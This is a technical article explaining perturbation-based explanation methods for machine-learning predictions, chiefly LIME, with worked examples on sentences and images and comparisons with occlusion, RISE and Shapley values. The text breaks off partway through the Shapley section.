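# Perturbation-based explanations such as LIME, and the selection of the top-k words or pixels

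## What a perturbation-based explanation is

A perturbation-based explanation accounts for a single prediction by a machine-learning model, such as its label for a film review or a photograph. To produce one, an analyst hides parts of the input, runs the model again on what remains, and scores each part by how much the output changes. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The user usually sees only the few words or image patches with the highest scores, highlighted on the original input.

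When a classifier rates a review 86% likely to be positive, a reader cannot tell from that figure which words produced it. The classifier may have responded to the praise, or to the name of an actor whose films got good reviews in the training data. The coloured words are meant to show which words mattered, but researchers disagree about how well they do this.

### Units, masks and scores

The classifier can be written as a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns the probability that *x* belongs to a certain class. When there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately, so *f* can return a single probability.

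A text model may turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and an image model receives three colour values for every pixel. Scores on those quantities would mean little to anyone, so Ribeiro and colleagues let the explanation use different units from the model. The analyst divides the input into units that are each kept or removed whole. In a text, these are words, tokens (the word fragments that language models read) or sentences. In an image, they are superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels.

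A mask *z* is a list with one entry per unit, 1 if the unit stays and 0 if the analyst hides it. The replacement rule specifies whether to delete a hidden unit or replace it with something such as a MASK token, grey or a blur. Applying *z* to the original input *x* gives a perturbed input, *h*(*z*), and the model's output on it is *f*(*h*(*z*)). A mask of all ones gives back *x*.

A unit's score, also called its attribution, is a number that measures the unit's effect on the output. The simplest score is the output on the full input minus the output with only that unit hidden.

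A hypothetical classifier rates the sentence "The acting is superb but the plot drags" 0.86 positive. Each word's score is the amount the rating falls when that word is deleted. Deleting "superb" lowers the rating to 0.31, so "superb" scores 0.55. Deleting "but" lowers it to 0.80, a score of 0.06. Deleting "drags" raises it to 0.93, a score of −0.07. The other five words each score between −0.02 and 0.02. Highlighting the two highest scores would show "superb" and "but". Highlighting the two largest effects, ignoring the sign, would show "superb" and "drags", which most people would find more sensible.

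Negative scores also occur in real models. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words one at a time from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Erasing "bonehead" from a review that called a film "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" moved the network's prediction closer to the correct label, which was strongly positive.

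### Five steps

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the units. This choice limits what the explanation can express at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the case of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro": the tone lies over the whole picture, so no selection of superpixels can convey it.
2. Hide some of them, by drawing up masks and applying a replacement rule. For images, LIME turns the hidden superpixels grey.
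3. Run the model on each perturbed input and record the output.
4. Turn the outputs into one score per unit. Subtraction will do if the analyst hides units one at a time. LIME hides many at once and fits a simple linear model to the results.
5. Show the *k* units with the highest scores and drop the rest. This is top-*k* selection, and the units that survive it, as the reader sees them, are the highlight.

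An input with *M* units has 2<sup>*M*</sup> possible masks, which is 256 for the eight-word sentence above and more than a trillion for a forty-word sentence. For a long text, nobody can run the model on all of them or read all the results. Step 4 therefore needs a rule that reduces a sample of outputs to one number per unit.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 existing methods of this kind. Each method is defined by how it removes parts of the input, which model output it measures, and how it summarises each part's effect. These three choices are independent, so Covert and colleagues could combine them to build and compare more than 60 new methods. They trace the underlying logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent, and attributes any difference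 in the outcome to that factor.

### Why the model can be anything

Only step 3 uses the model, and it requires only the model's output. The other four steps process the input or do arithmetic on recorded numbers. An analyst can therefore use the same code to explain a random forest, a neural network or a program on somebody else's server.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a companion position paper, uses LIME to explain how two very different classifiers treat the sentence "This is not bad." One is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and the other is an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in order and here uses sentence embeddings. LIME produces the same kind of bar chart for both. For the LSTM, it gives positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because only the two together make the sentence positive.

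Perturbation methods do not need access to a model's internals, and this has become more useful in practice. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that most of the strongest language models are proprietary and open to outsiders only through closed interfaces. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that users of commercial decision services cannot apply methods that need weights and gradients, but can still hide words and observe how the predicted probability changes. This requires the service to return a probability. A yes-or-no answer gives much less information because most deletions will not change it.

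The main alternatives use the model's internals. Gradient methods compute how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in each input value. Simonyan and colleagues used them in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) to draw maps for one image and one class. Covert and colleagues describe a gradient as an infinitesimal perturbation, and it may be a poor guide to what happens when a whole word is removed. Other researchers use attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a network draws on each token, but these can also mislead. Pruthi and colleagues, as described in the survey *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), trained a model to give almost no attention weight to "he" and "she" while it still used gender to make its predictions. Even in a model no one has manipulated, the strongest internal feature may not reflect the part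 of the input that most affects the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus found that the strongest feature in a network's fifth layer for a photograph of a car picked out the text on the bodywork, but the final output was most sensitive to the wheel.

Zeiler and Fergus learned about the wheel by occlusion, the earliest of these methods to become widely known for images. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the output at each position. On a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the top label to "tennis ball". Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already perturbed inputs to explain single classifications in 2010. LIME followed in 2016. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP computes its scores with a rule from game theory for dividing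 a payout among players. Perturbation is now also used to explain language models. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes LIME as still in wide use on text, and *RoPE-LIME* (2026) calls perturbation the primary means of explaining models whose internals are inaccessible.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that people tend to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

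An example from Lyu and colleagues shows how a faithful explanation can differ from a convincing one. A highlight on a favourable review picks out "the" and "a" but not "awesome" and "great". If a quirk of the training data has taught the classifier to rely on those function words, the highlight is faithful, but readers won't believe it. They would believe a highlight of "awesome" and "great", even though it would be wrong about this classifier. An odd-looking highlight can therefore come from either an odd model or a bad explanation, and a reader can't tell which from the highlight alone.

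Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's highlight for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so the classifier could use the word to predict the class. Its accuracy dropped to 57.3% on separately collected web pages about the two subjects. This evidence is consistent with a classifier that had learned patterns specific to newsgroups and little about religion, though it does not prove that those three words determined this prediction.

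Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the opposite failure with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's approval nor their improved performance can measure faithfulness. In their other example, a judge reads an explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes it describes how the program made the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

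Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition, and Lyu and colleagues find that researchers mostly define it by whichever test they run. Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating it as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and so will deviate from the model somewhere. They think it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

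### Why the list is short, and what that may cost

In step 5, LIME limits an explanation to *K* units so that readers can understand it. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. They used ten superpixels in their image examples and six words in one experiment with lay readers.

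They had no theory of the right number, and suggested that *K* could be as large as the user can handle. Users differ enormously in this respect. Their position paper cites a report of one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. Lyu and colleagues' survey describes a related principle, minimality, under which an explanation should use the smallest number of *necessary* factors. Fixing *K* keeps the number small but does not ensure that the discarded units were unnecessary.

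This is where the dispute lies: does the shortened list still report the model's behaviour? LIME and five other methods, as Lundberg and Lee showed, all approximate the model by a sum,

*f*(*h*(*z*)) ≈ φ<sub>0</sub> + φ<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + … + φ<sub>*M*</sub>*z*<sub>*M*</sub>,

where φ<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of unit *i*, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is its entry in the mask, and φ<sub>0</sub> is the sum's value when every unit is hidden. If one word scores 0.55 and the rest hardly anything, as with "superb", cutting the list costs almost nothing. Now imagine a review of 200 words in which ten words score 0.03 each and the other 190 score 0.002 each. The ten add up to 0.30 and the 190 to 0.38. A top-ten highlight leaves out more than half of the total effect, and it looks exactly like a highlight that leaves out none.

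The sum can also misrepresent the model because it gives each unit the same effect whatever else is present. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this independence as the assumption on which heat-maps rest, without endorsing it. The assumption fails for "This is not bad." because the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is there, which is called an interaction. A highlight limited to one word would present "bad" or "not" alone as the reason for a positive verdict.

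Attribution methods can rank features differently for the same prediction, and so produce different top-*k* lists. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Sarpong and Commey think asking which list is correct is usually a mistake, because every method makes its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent or for an input to be nearby. They want researchers to publish those assumptions with the heat-map. A highlight can still be tested on the model it describes. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) masks the top *k* tokens, or keeps only those, and measures how much probability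 the model still gives its answer.

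## How LIME explains a sentence and an image

LIME obtains its scores by regression. It hides units at random a few thousand times and finds the scores φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>*M*</sub> whose sum comes closest to the model's outputs. Perturbed inputs that resemble the original get more weight in this fit than those with most units hidden. The fitted sum is the surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the real model near one input.

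### Sampling and fitting

The algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues takes the model *f*, the input *x*, a number of samples *N*, a proximity function and a maximum explanation length *K*. It draws a mask *z*, runs the model on the perturbed input *h*(*z*), and stores the mask with the output and a proximity weight. After *N* rounds, a regression on the stored rows produces the scores. The running time depends on *N* and the speed of the model, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, explaining one prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop with *N* = 5,000. Explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

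For a text, the mask has one entry per distinct word. If "good" occurs ten times in a film review, LIME hides all ten occurrences or none, so the explanation cannot distinguish a "good" that praises the film from the "good" in "good grief".

To draw a mask, Ribeiro and colleagues first pick how many units it will hide, with every number equally likely, and then pick which ones at random. If they instead flipped a coin for each unit, a mask for a sentence of 40 distinct words would hide between 14 and 26 words about 96% of the time, and would hide five or fewer words less than once in a million draws. Picking the number first produces masks that hide five or fewer words in about one draw in eight, so the regression gets some examples that are still close to the original sentence.

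The proximity weight of a perturbed input is

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*<sup>2</sup>/σ<sup>2</sup>),

where *D* is its distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off. The weight is 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at distance σ and 0.02 at twice that distance. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, for text, and ordinary Euclidean distance for images.

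The surrogate, *g*(*z*), is the sum of φ<sub>0</sub> and the scores of the units that the mask keeps. LIME chooses the φs that minimise

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*h*(*z*)) − *g*(*z*)]<sup>2</sup>,

added up over all the sampled masks, on the condition that at most *K* of the scores differ from zero. Without that condition this would be ordinary weighted least squares, which a computer solves in one step.

### "Not bad overall", worked by hand

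A hypothetical sentiment classifier rates the phrase "not bad overall" 0.8 positive. Removing "not" lowers the rating to 0.1, removing "bad" lowers it to 0.3, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. Removing "overall" never changes the rating. Three words have only eight masks, so an analyst can run all of them instead of sampling.

| Words kept | Mask | Rating | Proximity weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
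| not bad overall | 1 1 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| not bad | 1 1 0 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| not overall | 1 0 1 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| bad overall | 0 1 1 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| not | 1 0 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| bad | 0 1 0 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| overall | 0 0 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| (nothing) | 0 0 0 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

If we ignore the last column for now and count all eight rows equally, a word's score is the average rating over the four masks that keep it minus the average over the four that hide it. For "not" this is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, for "bad" it is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and for "overall" it is zero. The intercept φ<sub>0</sub> is 0.275, so the surrogate predicts 0.275 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.575 for the full phrase, while the model's rating is 0.8.

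So "bad" hardly counts in this explanation, even though deleting it from the phrase would drop the rating from 0.8 to 0.3. The reason is easier to see if the classifier is written as a formula:

rating = 0.5 − 0.2 × not − 0.4 × bad + 0.9 × not × bad,

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is hidden. The last term is the interaction. A surrogate that only adds has no place to put it, so the regression has to spread the 0.9 over the two words and the intercept. With equal weights each word receives half of it, 0.45. That gives −0.2 + 0.45 = 0.25 for "not" and −0.4 + 0.45 = 0.05 for "bad". The score of 0.05 is the average of two large effects in opposite directions: "bad" adds 0.5 to the rating next to "not" and takes away 0.4 without it.

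Proximity weights change the division. The weights in the table follow the formula in LIME's released code, as reported in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021). A mask that keeps *m* of *M* words lies at cosine distance *D* = 1 − √(*m*/*M*) from the original, which is 0.18 with one of three words hidden and 0.42 with two hidden. The code computes the weight as exp(−*D*<sup>2</sup>/(2σ<sup>2</sup>)), with σ = 0.25. The 2016 formula does not have the 2 in the denominator.

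Refitting the eight rows with these weights gives 0.49 for "not", 0.29 for "bad" and 0.01 for "overall". The prediction for the full phrase rises to 0.73. Each word now receives 0.69 of the 0.9, because the most heavily weighted masks are near the full phrase, where "bad" usually has "not" beside it. The surrogate also fits its own rows better, with R<sup>2</sup>, the share of variation it accounts for, rising from 0.24 to 0.66.

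| Fit to the eight masks | not | bad | overall | Prediction for the full phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.575 |
| Weights as in the released code | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 2016 formula with σ = 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.77 |
| Kernel so narrow that only masks with at most one word hidden count | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The last row gives the same scores as hiding one word at a time and subtracting the new rating from the original. LIME with a narrow kernel therefore measures what each word contributes to the full phrase, while a wide kernel gives the word's average contribution across all fragments of the phrase. Both are reasonable things to measure, but the score of "bad" varies tenfold across the table even though the model and its rating of the phrase stay the same. None of the rows shows that "bad" helps only because "not"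 precedes it.

### Keeping only K words

In principle, finding the best surrogate with at most *K* non-zero scores requires fitting every possible set of *K* words. A sentence of 40 distinct words has 3,838,380 such sets when *K* is 6. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this search with a two-stage shortcut they call K-LASSO.

The Lasso is regression with a penalty added to the squared error. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the scores. A large enough penalty makes every score exactly zero. As the penalty shrinks, words enter the model, usually one at a time and roughly in order of how much each improves the fit. This sequence of models is called the Lasso path. K-LASSO follows the path until *K* words have non-zero scores. It then discards the scores, because the penalty has shrunk them, and refits the same *K* words by weighted least squares with no penalty.

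On the eight equally weighted masks, the Lasso shrinks each score toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. As that amount decreases, "not" enters the model first. "Bad" enters only when the amount falls below 0.05, and by then the Lasso's score for "not" has reached 0.20. With *K* = 1, K-LASSO keeps "not", and the second stage restores its score to 0.25.

With proximity weights, the refit undoes the shrinkage but also makes each score in a *K*-word explanation depend on which other words were selected. "Not" scores 0.49 when all three words are in the model and 0.44 when it is the only one. The heavily weighted masks hide one word each, so among them the presence of one word tends to go with the absence of another. When the other words are left out of the model, the score for "not" therefore includes part of their effect.

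### What the released software does

Most people who use LIME use a Python package, and it departs from the 2016 algorithm in several places. Its reference documentation, *lime package*, lists these defaults:

| Setting | Text | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 |
| Most units in the fitted surrogate | 10 | 100,000 |
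| Units shown | all that were fitted | 5, positive scores only |

Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the two kernel widths are effectively the same, because the text code multiplies distances by 100. They know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

The package follows the Lasso path only if the user asks for it. By default, if the user wants six units or fewer, it uses forward selection, which starts with an empty model and repeatedly adds the unit that improves the fit most. For longer explanations, it fits all the units once and keeps those with the largest scores, ignoring sign. The final fit is a ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the scores. With 5,000 samples and a few dozen words, this penalty is too small to matter, so Mardaoui and Garreau leave it out of their analysis.

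The way LIME samples text noticeably affects only short inputs. For each sample, the code draws the number of words to hide, from one up to all of them, so every row except the original text is missing at least one word. For "not bad overall", the full phrase supplies one row in 5,000, and the regression learns almost entirely from versions with words removed.

With many samples, the scores under this scheme settle at about 0.33 for "not", 0.13 for "bad" and −0.16 for "overall", and the surrogate predicts 0.50 for a phrase that the model rates 0.8. "Overall" now appears to count against the phrase by more than "bad" counts for it, although the classifier ignores "overall". This happens because, of the three rows with one word hidden, only the row missing "overall" keeps "not bad", and that row has the high rating, so the regression associates the absence of "overall" with a high rating.

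The error also affects which words are highlighted. If the user asks for two words, forward selection picks "not" first and then, by a small margin, "overall". Their refitted scores are 0.25 and −0.23. A reader would see two words of almost equal importance, although "overall" does nothing. The word "bad" would not be highlighted.

A three-word sentence is an extreme case. In a long review whose other words have no effect, the same classifier and default settings would give about 0.37 to "not", 0.17 to "bad" and close to zero to everything else. But people do use LIME on headlines, search queries and short answers. Users can detect the problem from two numbers the package returns, R<sup>2</sup> and the surrogate's prediction for the original input. In the three-word case, R<sup>2</sup> is 0.56, which looks tolerable. The surrogate's prediction is 0.50 against the model's 0.8, which is a much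 clearer warning and easy to check. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed giving users an estimate of how well the surrogate fits its samples.

Other implementations of LIME use different settings. A version for the statistical language R, documented in *Package 'lime'*, uses the same sample sizes as the Python version, but for images it requests 50 superpixels and a grey background. Interpreto, a newer explanation library, draws only 100 perturbed inputs and hides each unit with probability 0.5, which almost never produces a near neighbour of a long text. By default, it explains the model's logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.

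Changing only the output that LIME fits can change the word weights. On the log-odds scale, which is the logit scale for a classifier with two classes, an equally weighted fit to the eight masks gives "not" a weight of 1.37 and "bad" a weight of 0.02. The ratio of the two weights rises from 5:1 to about 75:1. Readers who are told only "we used LIME" cannot tell which output or other settings were used.

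### What happens with many samples

Some of these scores came from the limit that LIME's values approach as the number of samples grows. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that this limit exists for text and derived a formula for it. The limit depends only on the model, the document and LIME's settings. Their proof covers the package as it stood in October 2020, without the selection step.

The theorem is much less informative about how many samples LIME needs. The number it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with *e*<sup>10/σ²</sup>. At the default width, the second factor alone exceeds 10<sup>69</sup>, so the theorem guarantees nothing about 5,000 samples, and the variation in scores between runs has to be measured. Mardaoui and Garreau compared the formula with 100 runs at default settings and found close agreement in the two examples they plot.

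The formula implies that if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its LIME scores are the sums of theirs. This is why we can explain the rating formula for "not bad overall" one term at a time. We can also build the scores for larger models, such as a forest of decision trees, from the scores for a few elementary ones.

The simplest elementary model outputs 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise. LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0, as it should. The next case is a model that outputs 1 only if all of *p* particular words are present. In a long text with a very wide kernel, the formula gives each of those words

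6 / ((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)),

which is 0.5 for a pair and 0.3 for a trio. The other words get scores that shrink towards zero as the text gets longer.

A small decision tree can then be assembled from these pieces. Mardaoui and Garreau use one that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". As a formula this is

food + about × everything − food × about × everything.

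In the wide-kernel limit, "food" scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" score 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME at its default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, these three words stood out, and "food", which the tree checks first, scored highest.

This is a reason to fit many masks at once. The review contains all three words, so deleting any single one leaves the output at 1, and a method that hides one word at a time would score all three at zero. LIME finds them because some of its masks hide two or three of them together. It ranks the words correctly, but its scores don't show the rule that connects them, because a model that added 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two would have exactly the same scores.

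For linear models the result is a little less obvious, because these text classifiers usually start from TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. The version in the analysis also scales each document's list of values to length one, so when LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining ones go up. After accounting for this, the analysis finds that each word's score is about 1.36 times the product of its model coefficient and its TF-IDF value, and that words the model ignores score about zero. The constant is the same for every word, so the ranking is correct. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide kernel and a text in which no single word dominates, but the formula also matched runs at the default width on a document with 29 distinct words.

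These models least need an explanation, since a person can read a small tree or a list of coefficients directly. The proofs are best taken as a check that LIME does not fail where the right answer is known. They do not extend to neural networks, and because they omit selection, they apply to the full set of scores rather than the top *K*. Even the sign of a score can depend on the settings. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" has a negative score at a kernel width of 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

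### The newsgroup classifier

A more complicated model usually has no formula to compare the explanation against, so the analyst has to look for other evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for the newsgroup classifier whose highlighted words included "Posting" and "Host". The classifier was a support vector machine that worked on single words, and because its decision boundary was curved, it had no list of coefficients to read.

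With the headers removed from the posts, the classifier still relied on features that were useless outside the newsgroups, this time the names of frequent posters. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing by hand many of the features that would not generalize. It did worse than the original on held-out newsgroup posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but better on the 1,638 separately collected web pages (69.0% against 57.3%).

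The second comparison is stronger evidence than the highlight. LIME's score for "Posting" applies to one post and one classifier, and it comes from a surrogate that may fit badly. Retraining without such words directly tests whether the original classifier's accuracy depended on them, and some of it evidently did. The explanation was still useful because it helped the researchers see which words to test, which they could not have learned from the 94% accuracy.

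### Superpixels

For a photograph, LIME follows the same steps but uses superpixels instead of words and fills them with grey instead of deleting them. Ribeiro and colleagues leave the choice of segmentation open. The Python package uses the quickshift algorithm unless the user supplies another. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point whose coordinates are its colour and its position in the picture. It estimates the density of points around each one, links every pixel to its nearest neighbour in a denser spot, and cuts links longer than a set distance. Pixels that remain linked form one superpixel. Superpixels therefore tend to follow edges between colours and vary in size and shape.

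Ribeiro and colleagues' example is a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Inception's three most probable labels were "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. The researchers ran LIME once for each label with *K* = 10 and displayed the superpixels with positive scores, leaving the rest grey. The display for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the top label was wrong but the network had not behaved unreasonably.

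That is a fair reading, but the display supports only the narrower claim that versions of the picture with the fretboard visible tended to get a higher probability for "electric guitar" than versions without it. Because LIME hides each superpixel as a whole, it cannot show whether the network responded to the strings, the frets or the long straight shape. The display also leaves out negative scores. Inception's class probabilities have to add up to one, so hiding part of the guitar can raise the probability of "Labrador" even though the dog hasn't changed. A guitar superpixel may then get a negative score for "Labrador", which a reader who sees only positive superpixels will miss.

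Locality works differently for images. Both the R and Python versions of LIME hide each superpixel with probability 0.5, so with 50 superpixels, nearly every sample has between 18 and 32 hidden. A sample with five or fewer hidden would occur about twice in a billion draws, and LIME draws 1,000 by default. Apart from the original, all the pictures used in the fit are therefore about half grey. The proximity weights still give the less damaged pictures more influence, but none of those pictures is close to the original. LIME's explanation of an image therefore describes how the model behaves on half-hidden pictures, which may differ from how it behaves on the photograph.

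If each superpixel is shown or hidden by a coin flip and the samples have roughly equal weights, then with many samples a superpixel's score approaches the model's average output when that superpixel is visible minus its average output when it is hidden. For a model that just multiplies each pixel value by a coefficient and adds up the results, this equals the sum, over the pixels in the superpixel, of the coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. LIME recovers such a model exactly, but a superpixel that was already the fill colour scores zero, whatever its coefficients are.

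### How the segmentation limits the answer

The same formula shows how much the result depends on the segmentation. If the guitar's neck is a single superpixel and hiding it always lowers the "guitar" rating by 0.6, its score is 0.6. Now suppose the neck is split into four superpixels and the network recognises it only when all four are visible. Each quarter then affects the rating only when the other three are visible, which happens one time in eight, so each quarter scores 0.075. A patch of background with a steady effect of 0.1 would outrank every piece of the neck. Each quarter would also score 0.075 if any one of them were enough for recognition, because it would then matter only when the other three are hidden.

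The network and the photograph are the same in the two cases, but the neck ranks first in the first case and may not be highlighted in the second if *K* is small. Finer superpixels allow more precise outlines, but they divide an object's effect among more pieces, and *K* determines how many of those pieces a reader sees. Coarse superpixels can combine parts of different objects. If one patch contains the dog's paw and part of the guitar, the two share a score, and opposite effects can cancel out.

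No segmentation helps with the sepia photograph that a model labels "retro". LIME's output depends on how the model detects the tone. If a single visible patch of sepia is enough for the label, hiding a superpixel matters only when all the others are hidden too. With 50 superpixels, each score is 2<sup>−49</sup>, which is effectively zero, and the order of the top ten is arbitrary. If the model instead responds to the amount of sepia, each superpixel's score is proportional to its area, and LIME highlights the ten largest. That highlight would look like an ordinary explanation. If it covered the sky and a wall, a reader would probably conclude that the model had recognised something about them.

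## Other ways to score hidden parts: occlusion, random masks and Shapley values

LIME's scores for "not bad overall" changed with the kernel because each kernel averages a word's effect over a different mix of fragments. Other methods also hide units and record the model's output, but they compute the scores differently. Occlusion hides one unit at a time. RISE averages the output over thousands of random masks, and Shapley values average a unit's effect over every order in which the units could be added.

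### Occlusion

Occlusion, which for text often goes by the name leave-one-out, scores unit *i* as

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*).

Occlusion takes *M* + 1 model runs, one on the full input and one with each unit hidden. For "not bad overall", it gives the words scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0, the same as LIME with a very narrow kernel. It uses no sampling, so repeating it gives the same scores.

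These scores add up to 1.2, although deleting the whole phrase lowers the rating by only 0.3. They differ because the interaction between "not" and "bad" adds 0.9 to the rating. Deleting either word removes this interaction, so occlusion includes the full 0.9 in both scores.

Occlusion makes the opposite mistake when either of two units is enough to produce the output, as it would on the restaurant-review tree. Suppose a classifier rates any text 0.9 if it contains "superb" or "moving", and 0.5 otherwise. Deleting either word from "superb and moving" leaves the rating at 0.9, so both words score zero, although the rating depends on nothing else. In a longer review, a filler word with an effect of 0.01 would outrank them. Hiding words in pairs would solve this case but take 780 extra runs for a 40-word text, and it would still fail if a third word were also enough to produce the 0.9 rating.

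For images, the usual version is the sliding grey patch of Zeiler and Fergus. To score a pixel, the analyst centres the patch on it and subtracts the new class probability from the original one, as Agarwal and Nguyen describe in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). Doing this for every pixel of a 224 × 224 picture would take 50,176 runs. Agarwal and Nguyen instead moved a 29 × 29 patch in steps of three pixels, which takes 4,356 runs, and interpolated the resulting 66 × 66 map to full size. The method needs no segmentation, but someone has to choose the size, step and colour of the patch, and Agarwal and Nguyen warn that changing them can alter the map radically. Redundant evidence also remains a problem. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", covering one at a time will make it seem that neither matters.

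### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, as LIME does, but fit no surrogate. A pixel's score is the model's average output over the random masks that leave the pixel visible. With *N* masks *z*<sup>(1)</sup>, …, *z*<sup>(*N*)</sup>, each of which keeps a given pixel with probability *p*, the estimate is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> ≈ (1 / *Np*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*h*(*z*<sup>(*j*)</sup>)) *z*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(*j*)</sup>.

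RISE multiplies each mask by the model's output for that mask, adds up the results and rescales the total. Pixels that tend to be visible when the output is high get high scores.

Petsiuk and colleagues start each mask as a grid of 7 × 7 cells and switch each cell on with probability 0.5. They enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the picture, interpolating so that the edges between cells become gradual, and crop it at a random offset. The resulting soft mask has values between 0 and 1 and dims pixels by different amounts. They use cells because switching pixels on and off independently would allow 2<sup>50,176</sup> possible masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can swing a network's output for reasons unrelated to the picture's content.

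The random offset makes segmentation unnecessary. Cell boundaries fall in different places from one mask to the next, and every pixel has its own average, so the pixels in a fixed patch don't have to share a score. But the cells are still 32 pixels wide, so the map cannot show much finer detail.

In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. This is plausible, but the map alone cannot establish it.

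RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two standard image networks. Deleting pixels from the highest score down reduced ResNet50's confidence faster with RISE's ranking than with LIME's or a sliding patch's. But LIME had only 1,000 runs, and a 64-pixel-wide patch that moves eight pixels at a time has only 441 positions inside the picture. Some of RISE's advantage may come from using more runs.

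RISE's scores are also easy to misread. Covert and colleagues describe the score as the mean prediction when a pixel is included, so RISE never subtracts the mean prediction when the pixel is hidden. If we apply the formula to the words of "not bad overall", keeping each word half the time, we get 0.55 for "not", 0.45 for "bad" and 0.425 for "overall". The score for "overall" is the average rating over all eight masks, which any word with no effect would receive. Subtracting 0.425 from every score leaves 0.125, 0.025 and 0, half of what the equally weighted LIME fit gave. The raw scores rank the words correctly but are a poor measure of how much each word matters.

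A limited number of masks can also make the ranking less accurate. The formula divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, so a pixel that by chance is visible in 2,040 of 4,000 masks, instead of 2,000, gets a score about 2% too high. Petsiuk and colleagues report that some of their maps are noisy, especially for pictures with objects of different sizes.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the game-theory rule behind SHAP, which treats the units as players and the model's output as the payout they share. The method starts with an empty phrase, adds the words one at a time, and credits each word with the resulting change in the rating. This credit depends on the order in which the words are added, so the Shapley value averages it over all orders.

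"Not bad overall" has six orders. Because "overall" never changes the rating, all that matters is which of the other two words arrives first:

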